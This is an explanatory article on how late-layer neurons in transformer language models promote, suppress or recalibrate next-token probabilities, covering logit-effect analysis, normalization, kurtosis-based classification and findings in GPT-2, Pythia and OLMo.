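# Prediction, Suppression and Entropy Neurons: How Late-Layer Neurons Act on a Language Model's Output

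## How does a language model turn its final internal state into next-token probabilities?

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which has 50,257 entries in GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. To produce text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers, or blocks. Each block has an attention part, which carries information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The hidden units of the feed-forward part are the model's neurons.

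Most neurons affect the output only through other components, and researchers have not managed to describe most of them individually. Some neurons near the end of the model are exceptions. Prediction neurons raise the probability of a recognisable set of tokens, suppression neurons lower it, and entropy neurons change how confident the model is while barely changing its ranking of the tokens. Researchers worked out these roles between 2022 and 2024, in models that are small by today's standards. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, mainly used replicas of GPT-2 with a few hundred million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, used models with up to 7 billion. By comparison, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an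 open model with 501 billion. A late neuron might be easier to understand than an early one because very little stands between it and the output.

### One position in the last block

When a transformer reads "The capital of France is", it keeps one vector for each token position and uses the vector at "is" to predict the next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added. It has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 5,120 in Beam. No computation happens in the stream itself. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream, computes something from it and adds the result to the stream, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it.

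In the last block the vector at "is" goes through these steps:

1. Attention takes in a normalized copy of the stream, fetches information from earlier positions (that the country is France, say) and adds its output.
2. The feed-forward block, also known as the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), takes in a normalized copy of the new sum and adds its own output.
3. The final normalization rescales the finished vector.
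4. The unembedding, a matrix W_U with one row per vocabulary token, turns the rescaled vector into one score per token. These scores are the logits.
5. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

Late-layer neurons live in step 2. For a normalized input vector x, the MLP computes

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Here W_in and W_out are learned matrices, b_in and b_out are learned constant vectors, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. In GPT-2 it is GELU, which passes large positive numbers through almost unchanged and flattens negative ones to nearly zero. Neuron i owns one row of W_in, its input weights, and one column of W_out, its output weights. Its activation n_i is a single number, σ(w_in,i · x + b_in,i), and it is large when the stream points in the direction of the input weights. The block's output is then a sum over neurons:

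MLP(x) = n_1 w_out,1 + n_2 w_out,2 + … + b_out

So a neuron of this kind always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, and the text determines only the multiple.

Individual neurons are worth studying only because of σ. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that if two matrices followed each other with nothing in between, one could rotate the hidden layer by any angle, undo the rotation in the second matrix and get the same output. No hidden coordinate would then mean anything in particular. Because σ acts on each coordinate separately, it removes that freedom and makes single neurons more likely to carry a meaning of their own. The residual stream has no such function acting on it, so its individual coordinates are arbitrary and only directions in it matter.

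### Gated neurons

Most recent models use a different kind of neuron. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the single projection and its nonlinearity with the product of two projections. In the version that caught on, SwiGLU, a neuron has a gate weight vector as well as input weights, and its activation is

n_i = Swish(w_gate,i · x) × (w_in,i · x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

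The layer needs three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the comparison fair. The loss on held-out text still fell, from 1.677 with the older ReLU function to 1.636. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited the success to "divine benevolence". *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU, and Beam also uses it.

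The change to gated neurons matters more for interpreting single neurons than the small improvement in loss suggests. A GELU activation can be strongly positive but only slightly negative, so a GELU neuron either adds its output vector or has almost no effect. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. If the gate is open and w_in · x is negative, the neuron subtracts its output vector. The same neuron could therefore promote some tokens in one context and suppress them in another, so its output weights alone don't determine its role.

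Large models also tend to divide the feed-forward layer into "experts", only a few of which run on any token. Most of Beam's layers have 256 experts with 2,560 neurons each, and a router picks eight experts for each token. Each of these layers therefore has 655,360 neurons, of which 20,480 are used for any one token.

### The final normalization

Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the stream tends to get longer with depth, and by amounts that vary from token to token. Normalization brings it back to a standard size. GPT-2 does this with LayerNorm:

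LayerNorm(x) = (x − m(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε) ⊙ γ + β

The mean m(x) and variance Var(x) run over the entries of the one vector x. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero, ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and γ and β are learned vectors. Researchers usually fold γ and β into the matrix that comes next, which leaves the centring and the division as the parts to think about. Llama and most newer models use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced as a cheaper substitute:

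RMSNorm(x) = x / √((x_1² + … + x_d²)/d + ε) ⊙ γ

RMSNorm skips the centring and divides the entries by their root mean square. If the entries average zero, the division gives the same result as in LayerNorm. Zhang and Sennrich found that RMSNorm gave comparable quality to LayerNorm on translation and other tasks, with running times 7% to 64% shorter.

RMSNorm's lack of mean subtraction probably makes little difference for late neurons. Subtracting the mean removes the part of x that lies along the vector (1, 1, …, 1). Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, passed a million tokens of Wikipedia through five models with LayerNorm and two with RMSNorm, and found that on average the residual stream already had almost no component in that direction. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational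 Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) works out when LayerNorm can be replaced with RMSNorm without changing any prediction. Both methods divide the stream by a number that scales with it, so doubling the entire stream leaves the result unchanged. But adding a vector that lengthens the stream in one direction increases the divisor, which makes the components in the other directions smaller after the division.

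### Logits, entropy and loss

Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so the results are positive and add up to one. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but multiplying every logit by a constant changes them. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and after "The capital of France is" the logits are 2 for "Paris", 1 for "the" and 0 for "located". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The right half of the table repeats the calculation with every logit halved.

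| Next token | Logit | Probability | Loss if it comes next | Halved logit | Probability | Loss if it comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 0.665 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.506 | 0.68 |
| the | 1 | 0.245 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.307 | 1.18 |
| located | 0 | 0.090 | 2.41 | 0 | 0.186 | 1.68 |

The loss in the table is the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that training pushes down. For a single prediction it is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Entropy measures how spread out the prediction is, whatever comes next:

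H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + p_3 ln p_3)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and for three tokens it can reach at most ln 3, about 1.10. The original logits give an entropy of 0.83 and the halved ones 1.02. "Paris" stays on top in both cases, but the less confident model has a higher loss when "Paris" is right (0.68 against 0.41) and a lower loss when it is wrong. Training therefore rewards a model for matching its confidence to how often it is right, as well as for ranking the tokens correctly. Anything that changes the divisor in the final normalization can adjust that confidence.

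### Why the last layer has only one way out

The final residual stream is a sum, and the unembedding is linear, so the logits split into one contribution per component. In an RMSNorm model, a last-layer neuron adds n_i (W_U w_out,i) / s to the logits, where s is the size by which the final normalization divides. The neuron also slightly affects s, since its vector is part of the stream from which s is computed. It has no other effects, because no later layer can process its output and no later attention head can move it to another position. Stolfo and colleagues chose last-layer neurons for this reason.

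A neuron three blocks further back still has the direct route, because whatever it adds stays in the sum. But six later components, three attention parts and three MLPs, also read the stream containing its vector, and each may respond to it. Counting every subset of those six as a possible route gives 64 routes from the neuron to the logits at its own position, 63 of them indirect. Attention can also carry its effect to later positions in the text. A neuron that seems to promote "Paris" by the direct route might matter mostly because a later neuron responds to it and promotes something else. Many neurons share the stream. Elhage and colleagues note that an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have already written to the stream and as many have yet to read from it.

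The simple formula for a neuron's contribution needs extra factors in some current models. Others, such as the small bilingual models of *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), still use a plain path with a single RMSNorm before the unembedding. Beam also normalizes the output of each attention part and each MLP before adding it, so a last-layer neuron's contribution depends on how active the other neurons in its MLP are. It then squeezes the final logits to keep them within 30. DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek, 2026) widens the residual stream into several parallel streams. Each layer takes a weighted mixture of these streams as input and spreads its output over them, with weights that depend on the text.

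### Why single neurons are usually hard to read

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model has more features (properties worth tracking) than neurons, so it stores them as overlapping directions, each spread over several neurons. Since most features are absent from most texts, the overlaps rarely cause problems. If this is right, a single neuron is a poor unit of analysis. Gurnee and colleagues found some support for that when they compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point and looked for neurons that fire on the same inputs in all of them. Only 1% to 5% of neurons did, depending on the model, including 1,253 out of 98,304 in the medium-sized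 one.

One way to tell which neurons deserve attention is to look for unusually large weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every training step, so a weight stays large only if the loss keeps pushing it back up. At the peak rate Reflection AI used for Beam, a weight without that push would halve in about 3,800 steps, in a run of roughly 470,000. A neuron with unusually large weights is therefore probably doing something useful, even if nobody knows what it does.

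The other tool is ablation: replacing a neuron's activation with another value and measuring how the output changes. The replacement can be zero, the neuron's activation on another text, or its average activation, which is called mean ablation. For a last-layer neuron, mean ablation adds (average n_i − n_i) w_out,i to the finished stream. Some neurons are rarely at zero, so setting them to zero can put the model in a state it never enters by itself. Ferrando and colleagues also warn of self-repair, in which later components compensate for the ablated one and hide its importance. Ablation results are easier to trust in the last layer because no later components can compensate.

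The usual way to interpret a neuron is to collect the texts on which it fires and look for what they have in common, which treats the neuron as a detector. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2023), a set of informal research notes, suggested that some features are better thought of as actions, and compared them to motor neurons, the nerve cells that drive muscles. Its example was neurons at the end of a model that complete words made of several tokens. Every neuron has both input and output weights, so the two views differ in emphasis. But a late neuron may fire in many unrelated contexts and still have one simple effect on the output.

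Gurnee and colleagues took up the idea and found that, among the few neurons that recurred across their models, nearly all of those in the later layers promoted or suppressed tokens in a describable way. Superposition gives no obvious reason to expect this. If a model has so few neurons that most of them must serve several unrelated purposes, it is unclear why whole neurons would be devoted to raising the probability of years or to making its predictions slightly less confident.

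## How can a neuron's effect on the output be read from its weights?

A last-layer neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, w_out, to the residual stream. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix W_U gives the neuron's logit effect, W_U w_out, without running the model on any text. The logit effect has one entry per vocabulary token, and the entry for "Paris" is the dot product of w_out with the "Paris" row of W_U. If that entry is 0.3 and the neuron's activation is 20, the neuron adds 6/s to the logit of "Paris", where s is the number the final normalization divides by. Since s is the same for every token, sorting the entries ranks the tokens from those the neuron raises most to those it lowers most.

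### From the logit lens to single neurons

The idea began with the whole residual stream. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) took a 48-layer GPT-2 model and applied its final decoding step to the stream at earlier layers, skipping the layers in between. The resulting guesses were often sensible. On a passage containing "model with 175", the top guess at one stage was "million" and later became a comma (the right answer was "billion"). This method, called the logit lens, wasn't guaranteed to work, because every layer could rotate the stream and the model could still compute the same output. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why that doesn't happen. Each layer adds to the stream, so leaving it unchanged is the easy default, and weight decay penalizes many small changes less than one large one. nostalgebraist also warned that the stream probably holds information that a list of tokens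 can't show.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gives implausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that features can drift, so that different layers represent the same thing differently. This is a serious problem when using the unembedding to interpret the weights of a neuron in the middle of a model, but it matters much less for a last-layer neuron, whose output goes to the unembedding next.

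Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, moved from the whole stream to single neurons. If one leaves out the normalization, adding n_i w_out,i to the stream changes each token's probability like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(n_i × the token's entry in W_U w_out,i)

One part of the exponent depends only on the weights, and the other, the activation, depends only on the text. The weights therefore give the whole vocabulary a fixed ranking, which the neuron applies more or less strongly depending on the text.

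To test whether such rankings are meaningful, Geva and colleagues sampled ten neurons per layer from the 12-layer GPT-2 and from WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. Graduate students read the top 30 tokens for each neuron and marked any pattern that at least four of the tokens shared. One GPT-2 neuron had "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" near the top, and another had "kg", "percent", "yards" and "pounds". In GPT-2, 37% of the top tokens belonged to some pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread. In WikiLM, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%.

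The random vectors are an important control because people evidently find patterns in noise. Even so, most of the top tokens in GPT-2 fitted no pattern. The researchers think their figures are too low, because many tokens are rare words or fragments and some patterns take specialist knowledge to spot. Single neurons were easier to read than the sum of all the neurons in a layer. Leaving aside common function words and punctuation, the students could assign only 11.8% of the top tokens for a whole GPT-2 layer to a pattern.

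The same researchers asked whether a token reaches the top of the ranking because neurons push it up or because they push other tokens down. They ran a 24-layer GPT-2 on 2,000 examples and looked at the ten neurons with the largest outputs in each layer. When a layer moved the model's eventual answer into first place, the strongest push on that token from any of the ten neurons averaged 8.5, and the mean push was 1.3. When a layer moved a token out of first place, the mean push on that token was only 0.1. This suggests that tokens lost first place mostly because other tokens overtook them. WikiLM showed a similar but much weaker pattern.

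The exception was in the last two layers of GPT-2 and the last three of WikiLM, where some dominant neurons sharply lowered the leading token's score. Geva and colleagues traced the extreme scores to small groups of neurons, 1.7% of the total in GPT-2. Some were in the upper layers and promoted very unlikely tokens, and others were spread over all layers and promoted common words. They were active mostly on very short inputs and on easy predictions, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence.

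A neuron's token list is useful only if it predicts what happens when the neuron is active. In less than five minutes, Geva and colleagues picked ten GPT-2 neurons whose top tokens were words such as "safe", "thank" and "peaceful". They then held the neurons' activations at 3. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting text, as measured by its perplexity, which rose from 21.7 to 25.3. The experiment supports reading neurons this way in general, though it tested all ten at once and at an activation the researchers chose.

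In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended the method to the rest of the model, including attention and the neurons' input weights. Multiplying a neuron's input weights by the token vectors gives a list of the tokens it responds to, which can be compared with the list of tokens it promotes. In GPT-2 Medium, the two lists, each of 100 tokens, overlapped by at least 15% for about one neuron in twenty, often around a topic such as months or body organs. By this measure, we can infer little about what activates most neurons from the tokens they promote.

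Their best evidence that the vocabulary is a natural frame of reference came from comparing copies of BERT, an older Google model, that had started training from different random values. Each layer of one copy tended to match the same layer of the other when they expressed the weights as scores over tokens, but the matches looked random when they compared the raw weights. Two models can store the same information along unrelated directions, but if they share a vocabulary, their outputs must be scores over the same tokens.

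### Preparing the weights

Multiplying the raw W_U by the raw w_out can give a misleading list, because some parts of both have no effect on the model's predictions and the normalization has learned parameters. The normalization's division changes only a vector's length, but its mean subtraction can also change the direction, as can its learned scale γ, which stretches some coordinates more than others. Dar and colleagues ignored the normalization on the grounds that it changes only length.

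Geva and colleagues measured the effect of LayerNorm by comparing each GPT-2 neuron's top 30 tokens with and without it. On average, 64.5% of the tokens that appeared on either list appeared on both, which means the lists shared 23 or 24 of their 30 tokens. Dividing all the token scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the differences must come from the other parts of LayerNorm. The broad topic of the tokens usually stays the same, but the details can change.

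Gurnee and colleagues therefore rewrote the weights before measuring anything. They used three standard steps, and each leaves the predictions exactly as they were.

1. Folding in the learned scale. Write x̂ for the stream after centring and division. LayerNorm then multiplies it by γ and adds β, and the unembedding multiplies the result by W_U. Since W_U(γ ⊙ x̂ + β) = (W_U diag(γ)) x̂ + W_U β, one can multiply each column of W_U by the matching entry of γ once and for all, and keep W_U β as a fixed list of additions to the logits. The logits come out the same. Suppose a neuron writes mainly to a coordinate where γ is 0.2. Without folding, its logit effect would look five times too large.

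2. Centring the output weights. This step subtracts the average entry of w_out from every entry. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the whole stream anyway, so it would have removed that part of the neuron's output. Take a stream (4, 0, 2) and output weights (3, 1, 2). Adding them gives (7, 1, 4), which LayerNorm centres to (3, −3, 0). The centred output weights are (1, −1, 0). Adding those instead gives (5, −1, 2), which also centres to (3, −3, 0).

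3. Centring the unembedding. This step subtracts the average row of W_U from every row, which lowers all the logits at a given position by the same amount. The logits do change here, but softmax ignores a shift that all tokens share, so the probabilities stay the same. A neuron that added 5 to every logit would have looked powerful before this step. Afterwards its logit effect is zero, which is right, because it has no influence on the prediction.

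Folding and centring also apply to the weights inside the model that read from the residual stream, because a LayerNorm comes before each of those reads too. After the third step, every neuron's logit effects average zero over the vocabulary, so a positive entry means the neuron raises that token's logit relative to the average token's.

The second step would change the output of newer models that use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, so one should skip it for those models. The third step only requires that softmax be applied directly to the logits. If a model squeezes its logits into a fixed range before softmax, subtracting a constant before the squeeze can change the output.

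### Sorting neurons by the shape of the logit effect

Nobody can read 50,257 numbers for each of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 Medium. Gurnee and colleagues reduced each list to a few statistics about its shape. For most of this they used the cosine similarity between w_out and each token's row u_t of the unembedding:

cos(u_t, w_out) = (u_t · w_out) / (|u_t| |w_out|)

Dividing by the two lengths keeps a token from standing out merely because its row is long. Write c_t for the value at token t, μ for the average over the vocabulary and σ for the standard deviation. The three statistics are then:

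- variance = average of (c_t − μ)²
- skew = average of ((c_t − μ)/σ)³
- kurtosis = average of ((c_t − μ)/σ)⁴

Variance measures how widely the neuron's effects vary across tokens. Skew is positive if the extreme values lie above the average and negative if they lie below. Kurtosis is large when a few tokens lie many standard deviations from the average. Prediction and suppression neurons strongly affect a small set of tokens, so both have high kurtosis, but prediction neurons have positive skew and suppression neurons have negative skew. A partition neuron raises or lowers the logits of most of the vocabulary, so it has high variance. One in GPT-2 Medium raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the rest.

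If the variance of a neuron's logit effect is near zero, the neuron hardly changes any token's logit relative to any other's. In GPT-2 Medium, the neuron with the lowest variance had the 15th largest weights, even though such low variance would normally suggest a useless neuron. This neuron became the first known entropy neuron.

Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the logits of ten tokens in a 1,000-token vocabulary and nothing to the other 990. For simplicity, this example uses the statistics of these additions instead of the cosines. The mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99), or 0.0995. Each of the ten tokens lies 9.95 standard deviations above the mean, and the rest lie 0.1 below it. Raising 9.95 to the fourth power gives about 9,800, and since the ten tokens make up a hundredth of the vocabulary, they contribute 98 to the kurtosis. The other 990 together contribute about 0.0001.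 The same calculation with third powers gives a skew of 9.8.

| What the neuron does to 1,000 tokens | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis | Kurtosis minus 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 to 10 tokens | 0.0099 | 9.8 | 98 | 95 |
| Subtracts 1 from 10 tokens | 0.0099 | −9.8 | 98 | 95 |
| Adds 1 to 500 and subtracts 1 from 500 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Adds 1 to 10 and subtracts 1 from another 10 | 0.02 | 0 | 50 | 47 |
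| Adds 0.001 to 10 tokens | 0.0000000099 | 9.8 | 98 | 95 |

Flipping the sign of the logit effect flips the sign of the skew and leaves the kurtosis unchanged. An even split has the lowest possible kurtosis of any distribution. The fourth neuron is neither a pure prediction neuron nor a pure suppression neuron, and only its skew shows this. The last row shows that a neuron with almost no effect can have the same skew and kurtosis as a strong one, because neither measure depends on the size of the effect.

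The final column is there because papers use two conventions for kurtosis. A Gaussian, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3, but some authors subtract 3 to make it 0 and usually call the result excess kurtosis. Gurnee and colleagues put the Gaussian at 3, while Gerstner and Schütze use excess kurtosis. The difference hardly matters at 98 but matters a lot for a neuron near 3.

Real neurons are always noisier than this, and kurtosis is sensitive to noise. If the first neuron in the table also raised or lowered every token at random, with a standard deviation of 0.1, its kurtosis would fall from 98 to about 27 and its skew from 9.8 to about 3.5, even though it would still raise the same ten tokens by about the same amount.

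Any cutoff is therefore partly a matter of choice. Gurnee and colleagues used a kurtosis above 10 when they counted how skew was distributed near the end of GPT-2 Medium. An all-or-nothing neuron could meet that cutoff while affecting up to 83 of every 1,000 tokens. Gerstner and Schütze were far stricter with OLMo-7B, an open model from 2024 with gated neurons. They first set the variance cutoff so that exactly 1,000 neurons counted as partition neurons, then raised the kurtosis cutoff until the groups no longer overlapped. The resulting cutoff was an excess kurtosis of 231, which an all-or-nothing neuron could reach only by affecting four or fewer of every 1,000 tokens. With these cutoffs, 1,729 of OLMo-7B's 352,256 neurons counted as prediction or suppression neurons. That number can't be compared directly with counts from GPT-2.

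None of these statistics shows whether the affected tokens have anything in common. Kurtosis is the same whether a neuron raises the tokens for ten different years or ten unrelated word fragments, as long as the effects are the same size. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran several hundred automated tests, each based on a yes-or-no property of a token, such as whether it contains a digit. Each test splits the vocabulary by the property, and its score is the fraction of the variance in the logit effect that the split explains. If the ten raised tokens in the example are exactly the ones with the property, the score is 1. If the property holds for twenty tokens, including those ten, the score is about 0.49. The tests can detect only properties that someone thought to include.

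*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) adds evidence that high kurtosis tends to go with coherent meaning. It compared neurons that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B with random neurons from the same layers. The typical concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama and 95% in OLMo. In a related OLMo model, kurtosis rose sharply early in training, so high kurtosis isn't just a product of the architecture. The paper also uses kurtosis to split one neuron's weights into several groups of tokens.

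Avrahamy and colleagues also had to deal with tokens so rare in training that their vectors are badly learned. These vectors can have extreme lengths, and a search for high kurtosis tends to pick them out, so the researchers excluded the known cases.

### Why the sign is ambiguous in gated neurons

For a GELU neuron, the sign of the skew is nearly enough to tell promotion from suppression, because strong activations are always positive. Slightly negative activations reverse the neuron's effect, and Geva and colleagues sometimes found them among the ten largest contributions in a GPT-2 layer. But GELU never goes below about −0.17, so these reversals are small unless the output weights are very large.

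The problem is more basic for gated neurons, whose activation is Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x). Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out doesn't change what the neuron does, since the two minus signs cancel. But the flip turns a skew of 9.8 into −9.8, so two neurons that behave identically on every text can look like a prediction neuron and a suppression neuron. Nothing in training favors either version. Kurtosis and variance are the same for both, so the weights still show which tokens a gated neuron affects, but not whether it promotes or suppresses them.

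Gerstner and Schütze tried to guess the direction from the other weights. A gated neuron is strongly active only when w_gate · x is clearly positive. If w_in points roughly the same way as w_gate, w_in · x will usually be positive too, making the activation positive. If w_in points the opposite way, the activation will usually be negative. Their rule therefore multiplies the skew by cos(w_in, w_gate) and takes the sign of the product. Using this rule, they labelled 1,319 neurons in OLMo-7B as prediction neurons and 410 as suppression neurons.

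They call the rule "not very trustworthy", and their case studies support this. They examined six of the labelled neurons on 20 million tokens of text and recorded each neuron's strongest positive and negative activations. The label agrees with the strongest activation in four of the six. For example, neuron 10972 in layer 30 has output weights that point away from "when", but its strongest activation was negative (−6.14, against a positive peak of 2.67), so it promotes "when", which matches its label.

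The rule failed in the other two cases. Neuron 4180 in layer 29 was the clearest suppression neuron found among those whose output weights resemble neither set of reading weights, and its tokens are forms of "there". Yet its strongest activation, 14.41, promoted "there", on a text that continued "here or there". Its cos(w_in, w_gate) was −0.03, too close to zero for the rule to be of much use. Neuron 9634 in layer 31 had a clearly negative cosine, −0.72, which should have made its activations negative and its effect on "again" positive. But its activations were often positive, and the largest one lowered "again".

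The rule's error rate can't be estimated from six hand-picked neurons. But in the 12 gated models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, cos(w_in, w_gate) was close to zero for most neurons, so the rule often has little basis for predicting the sign. The dependable way to find the sign is to run the model on text and record it.

### Indirect routes and the fixed normalization

For a neuron before the last layer, the logit effect measures only the neuron's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers. In that case, a clear list of tokens suggests a good hypothesis about the neuron's role, which an ablation can test.

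The final normalization causes errors even in the last layer. To turn a logit effect into an actual change in the logits, researchers usually take the divisor s from the normal run of the model and treat it as fixed. But removing the neuron would change s as well. Let r be the finished stream, c the part that the neuron added, and s′ the divisor without c. With the prepared weights:

- the true effect of c on the logits is W_U r/s − W_U (r − c)/s′
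- the fixed-normalization estimate is W_U c/s
- the true effect minus the estimate is (1/s − 1/s′) W_U (r − c)

The last line equals the logits that the rest of the stream would produce, multiplied by a single number. If the neuron lengthens the stream, s is larger than s′ and this number is negative, so the other components' contributions to the logits all shrink in the same proportion.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error in practice. For every attention head in GPT-2 Small, they compared the estimated direct effect on the logit of the correct next token with the true effect, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. On average, the estimate was off by 49% of the size of the true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). In a copy of the model whose normalization they had changed to divide by a fixed number,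 the error was exactly zero, as the algebra requires.

That figure is for attention heads and can't be assumed to hold for neurons. A head's output is a different vector on every text, and it is often much larger than a single neuron's. But a smaller output doesn't necessarily reduce the relative error, because when c is short, the estimate and the error both shrink roughly in proportion to its length. The relative error depends more on the angle between c and the rest of the stream. When they are at right angles, a short c barely changes the divisor and the estimate is good.

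The error probably matters little when interpreting a typical prediction or suppression neuron, because the neuron has a large direct effect on a few tokens, and rescaling the other logits doesn't change which tokens those are. The approximation fails completely for a neuron whose estimated effect on every logit is close to zero, because any effect it has on the output then comes through the change in s.

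## Which neurons promote or suppress sets of tokens, and where in the model are they?

One neuron in GPT-2 Medium raises the logits of whole numbers from 1700 to 2050 and barely changes the rest. Most numbers in that range are years in ordinary text, so Gurnee and colleagues describe the neuron as predicting years. It is their main example of a prediction neuron. Their example of a suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an open parenthesis.

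Their partition neuron raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers the others. GPT-2 marks the start of a new word by putting the space inside the token. With a space in front, "house" starts a word, and without one it can finish a word, as in "greenhouse". The neuron therefore shifts probability toward starting a new word and away from the alternatives, such as finishing the current word or adding a comma.

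Other neurons act on second-person pronouns or single-digit numbers. Gurnee and colleagues also found clusters of neurons that affect the same tokens, sometimes in opposite directions. For example, some neurons raise the logits of year tokens and others lower them.

### How automated tests labelled the neurons

Gurnee and colleagues originally wrote their automated yes-or-no tests to describe what makes a neuron fire. Some of the answers come from spaCy, a program that tags parts of speech and other grammatical features. Running the same tests on a neuron's logit effect instead of its activations gives a label for what the neuron does to the output.

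If v is the logit effect and β is the fraction of tokens for which the answer is yes, the share of the variance that a test explains is:

score = 1 − [β × (variance of v among the yes tokens) + (1 − β) × (variance of v among the no tokens)] / (variance of v among all tokens)

The score depends heavily on how many tokens have the property. Suppose a neuron raises one set of tokens by 1 on average and the others by 0, with random noise of standard deviation 0.1 in both groups. In GPT-2's vocabulary, a test for exactly the right set would give these scores:

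| Tokens in the set | Share of the vocabulary | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 0.02 |
| 351 (one for each year from 1700 to 2050) | 0.7% | 0.41 |
| 25,128 | 50% | 0.96 |

The first neuron raises its ten tokens by ten times the noise, but the test explains only 2% of the variance because the small random effects on the other 50,247 tokens add up to much more. So a low score doesn't mean that a neuron's effect is vague. Comparing different tests on the same neuron makes more sense than comparing scores across neurons. Partition neurons also score higher than neurons for small sets, even if both separate their tokens equally well.

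### Promotion first, suppression last

To locate these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues calculated the kurtosis and skew of the token similarities for every neuron in five copies of GPT-2 Medium, almost half a million neurons. Each copy has 24 layers with 4,096 neurons each. Prediction neurons become more and more common after about the middle of the model. At the very end, suppression neurons suddenly become much more common.

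The pattern was nearly the same in all five copies, so it can't be an accident of one training run. Individual neurons were less consistent, and few had a close match in the other copies. But the copies differed only in their random starting values, so we can't tell from them whether the pattern comes from the data, the architecture or the task of predicting the next token.

GPT-2's tied embeddings could also have produced the pattern artificially. The model uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into logits. A neuron whose output weights line up with the vectors for years might therefore be predicting a year, or it might be changing the stream's record of a year that the model has just read. The logit effect looks the same in both cases, so a late layer full of apparent suppression neurons might only be erasing information about the input.

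The pattern doesn't require tied embeddings. Gurnee and colleagues got largely the same results when they repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI, has separate embedding and unembedding matrices. A Pythia neuron that edits the representation of the input token should therefore align with the embedding matrix, but not necessarily with the unembedding matrix.

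The pattern held in the Pythia models even though they were also trained on a different collection of text from GPT-2 and run each layer's attention and MLP in parallel instead of one after the other.

Geva and colleagues concluded that MLPs build predictions by promoting concepts. Based on these findings, Gurnee and colleagues argue instead that late MLPs build predictions by both promoting and suppressing concepts. The two sets of results are fairly consistent, since Geva and colleagues had already noticed neurons in the last two layers of a 24-layer GPT-2 that sharply suppressed the leading token.

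### Four stages of inference

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, built the depth pattern into a broader account of what happens between a transformer's first layer and its last. They eventually covered 16 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They propose four stages:

1. **Detokenization.** Early layers join tokens into words and names. Without the first layer, every model they tested fails badly, and early attention heads look mostly at the few tokens just before the current one.
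2. **Feature engineering.** The model works out properties of the text without yet turning them into a prediction. Simple classifiers trained on the residual stream are best at telling whether "bank" means the same thing in two sentences around the middle of the model. At that point, the logit lens still gives very uncertain predictions.
3. **Prediction ensembling.** From about the midpoint, the logit lens predictions become more confident and move towards the final output. Prediction neurons appear, and many of them contribute to one prediction.
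4. **Residual sharpening.** In the last layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, and the MLPs add longer vectors to the stream. The prediction usually narrows further.

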